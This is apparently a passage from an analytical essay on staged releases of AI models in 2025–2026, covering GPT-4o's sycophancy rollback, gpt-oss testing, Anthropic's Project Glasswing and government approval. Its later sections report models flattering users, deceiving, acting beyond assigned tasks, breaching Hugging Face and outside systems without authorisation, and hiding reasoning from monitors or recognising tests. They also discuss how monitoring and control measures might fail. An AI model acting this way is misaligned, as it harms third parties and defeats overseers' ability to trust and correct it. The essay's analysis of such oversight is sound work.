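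The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

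The trial's main fault was probably how OpenAI judged it, rather than its small size. OpenAI used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use, which can favor sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. The company noticed the sycophancy within two days of the full rollout, so it cannot have been a one-in-100,000 event, and many users in the A/B test must have encountered it.

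OpenAI had made this worse in training by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It had therefore relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. A trial with ten times as many users, judged in the same way, would have made OpenAI more confident in its wrong conclusion.

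A slower rollout might still have helped. OpenAI went from a small test to its whole audience in about a day, then needed two days of monitoring to see the problem. If it had paused at 1% of users for those two days, it might have received similar complaints with about 5 million people using the model instead of 500 million. This assumes the company would have paid attention to what people wrote as well as their ratings.

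Hosted access limited the damage because OpenAI could replace the model for everyone within days. But a rollback cannot undo what people have already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers are not a representative sample, but they can describe a problem that nobody thought to measure. NIST's draft would not have required any of these changes even if it had been binding, because it covers deliberate misuse, not accidental harm.

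### Testing before an irreversible release

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company had planned to release them earlier in the summer, but in July it postponed the launch to run more safety tests because it would not be able to undo the release.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used the delay to test a deliberately misused version of gpt-oss, which they described in a paper published with the weights. They had further trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a computer system.

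Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing it.

This was better evidence for judging open weights than a trial of a hosted model that found no harm would have been. The researchers measured what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, so their result did not depend on whether an attacker happened to take part in a trial.

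But OpenAI's researchers examined only two dangers, both chosen in advance. OpenAI could have looked for unforeseen ones too by first offering gpt-oss to the public through its API, as NIST suggests, but it published the weights directly. The test also measured what the researchers could achieve with the training methods of 2025. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with better methods, and NIST's margin of safety is supposed to cover such later improvements.

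## Restricted releases and government approval in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it already knew could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without human help. It designed the first stage mainly to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, and less to reveal the model's faults.

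### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched this stage, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All had hosted access only. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

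Mythos Preview was much better at attacking software than Anthropic's previous best model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, repeats Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the earlier model produced two.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, meaning flaws rated high or critical on the industry's severity scale. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 91% to be real flaws and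 62% to be serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

Garrity (2026) repeated the count in September for the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's public ledger then showed 202 fixes, compared with 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

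| Date | What the total covers | Found or reported | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws found by about 50 partners | Over 10,000 found | No total given |
| 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects | 530 reported | 75 |
| September | Findings of any severity | 26,153 found, about 2,500 of them reported | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

The shares of flaws patched by May (14%) and by September (under 1%) are not directly comparable. The May figure is a share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to a maintainer, while the September figure is a share of everything the models had flagged, about nine-tenths of which Anthropic had not yet reported. Of the findings that had reached a maintainer by September, the ledger shows about 8% as fixed.

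### What the head start was worth

A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to any attacker who also finds it. If attackers had obtained an equivalent model on 22 May, up to 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported would still have been open to them, along with another 827 it had confirmed but not yet reported. Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The industry therefore usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw.

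Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers usually have 90 days to act before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. Maintainers also had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By September the 90 days had passed for every flaw Anthropic had reported by May, so the first explanation no longer applied to them. The ledger still listed 2,096 reported findings without a confirmed fix, although some of those reports were newer. The shortage of people to check and repair code therefore looks like the main cause. If so, giving the model to more people who search for flaws would mostly add to the findings waiting to be checked and fixed.

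Organisations that control their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own code. The head start seems to have been most useful to companies with spare engineers and least useful to volunteer projects that much of the internet depends on.

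Its value also depends on how long it lasted, and under the useful-delay rule it ends when a rival has an equivalent model. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Schneier thought the lead was smaller. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he noted that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws as Anthropic using older, cheaper public models. He added that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, so Aisle's result does not show that those models matched Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks.

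OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 149 days after Glasswing began, was the clearest sign of a rival catching up. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This closely resembles Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, though it is not a direct comparison of the two models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

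The UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so an open-weight equivalent is projected to appear between August and November. Defenders therefore had roughly five months before comparable abilities began to spread, and in that time open-source maintainers fixed a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had found.

### The objections to Glasswing

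Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained mainly that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. He and Lie wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. If a tool flags thousands of harmless pieces of code, skilled people still have to sort the results, and a list of its best finds does not show how much sorting they did.

Anthropic replied that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk, and promised more details once patches were in wide use. This is a good reason to withhold details of the flaws, but not error rates. Anthropic did publish some error rates in May, including the 91% figure for real flaws. But Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that it was "just not true" that Mythos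 found flaws better than other models.

He seems to have overstated the last point. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But the ledger supports his doubts about the data. Garrity counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, more than the 202 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability.

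Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They thought it sensible to begin with the largest software vendors, but this left out makers of medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker with specialist knowledge could use such a model to great effect against these products. They wanted access for academics and specialists in those fields, independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

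Anthropic partly met this objection in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including new partners in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is defensible, but Anthropic both set that rule and applied it. Anthropic also accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than a programme of 200 partners can supply.

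Despite vetting, a few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview through a contractor from the first day. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

### Approval by the US government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that would add a government stage before the trusted-partner stage. Under the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft proposed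 90 days.

Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that its details were still not public. By then the government had intervened twice without the scheme.

The first intervention concerned two models that Anthropic launched on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for vetted users, and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but stronger safeguards, was for the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it took both models offline for everyone.

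Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the concern. Anthropic understood that it involved a narrow method of getting Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said it had seen this method uncover only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

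This was an argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for another AI security company, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of the research. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

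On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic agreed to give the government future frontier models to test before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

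It is hard to say whether taking the models offline made anyone safer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. The order also left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the purpose of restricting that model was to help them.

The second intervention came on the day Mythos 5 returned. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved customers. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. The company thought the model was below OpenAI's risk threshold and better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it could not rule out unforeseen risks when users combined the model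 with other tools.

OpenAI objected to making government approval the "long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks. By late September it had launched a successor, GPT-6 Sol. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Schneier and Lie had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in April. Government approval changed who chose the early users, but it did not give outsiders published criteria for judging the choice.

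### Models stopped before the public stage

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved rather than what attackers might do with it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay and quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the model's greater persistence in completing tasks. On 30 September Google limited the release of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

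OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold a model back at a commercial cost. However, OpenAI's staff found the problem in internal tests rather than through staged access, so the model had already been running inside the company.

Several of the year's worst incidents happened inside companies. MacRumors (2026) reported that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, without anyone directing them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI then paused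 training of its most advanced models.

These cases show that limiting the number of customers, as developers have usually done in staged releases, does not protect a third party whose systems a model attacks during testing. The June order leaves the same gap. A developer may ask the government to assess a model under development, but the 30-day access period comes before a planned release, so it does not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

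The gap matters more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

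Critics also worry that a model might behave well in a small, closely watched trial and cause harm only once many people are using it. If the model can tell the two situations apart, the trial may show no harm however long it runs.

Some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that they should also consider signs that the model recognises tests. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

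Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face breach, attributed the agents' behaviour to a drive for high test scores rather than a long-term scheme. This is only partly reassuring, because a model does not need a long-term scheme to pass a trial if training has taught it to behave well whenever it seems to be under assessment.

### Staging internal use

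A developer can also apply stages inside the company by gradually widening what a model may do instead of who may use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way to run code and reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, giving priority to safety research.

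For two weeks, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller runs. New monitoring covered all training of this kind and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

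Similarly, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. It had resumed most of that training by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

These measures answer the objection in principle, because a company can limit a model's tools and network connections before it has any customers. They are less convincing against a model that conceals what it is doing, since each decision to relax a limit depends on what the monitors detect. The company also makes each decision itself, under the same commercial pressure that it faces in a public release. Employees at both companies told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

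At the start of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing models to the public while holding stronger ones back. OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to paying users in ChatGPT's Chat tab on 23 November, the day before Mills's report appeared. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow later releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Mills reports that debate about internal-only models is continuing and that neither company has made a decision.
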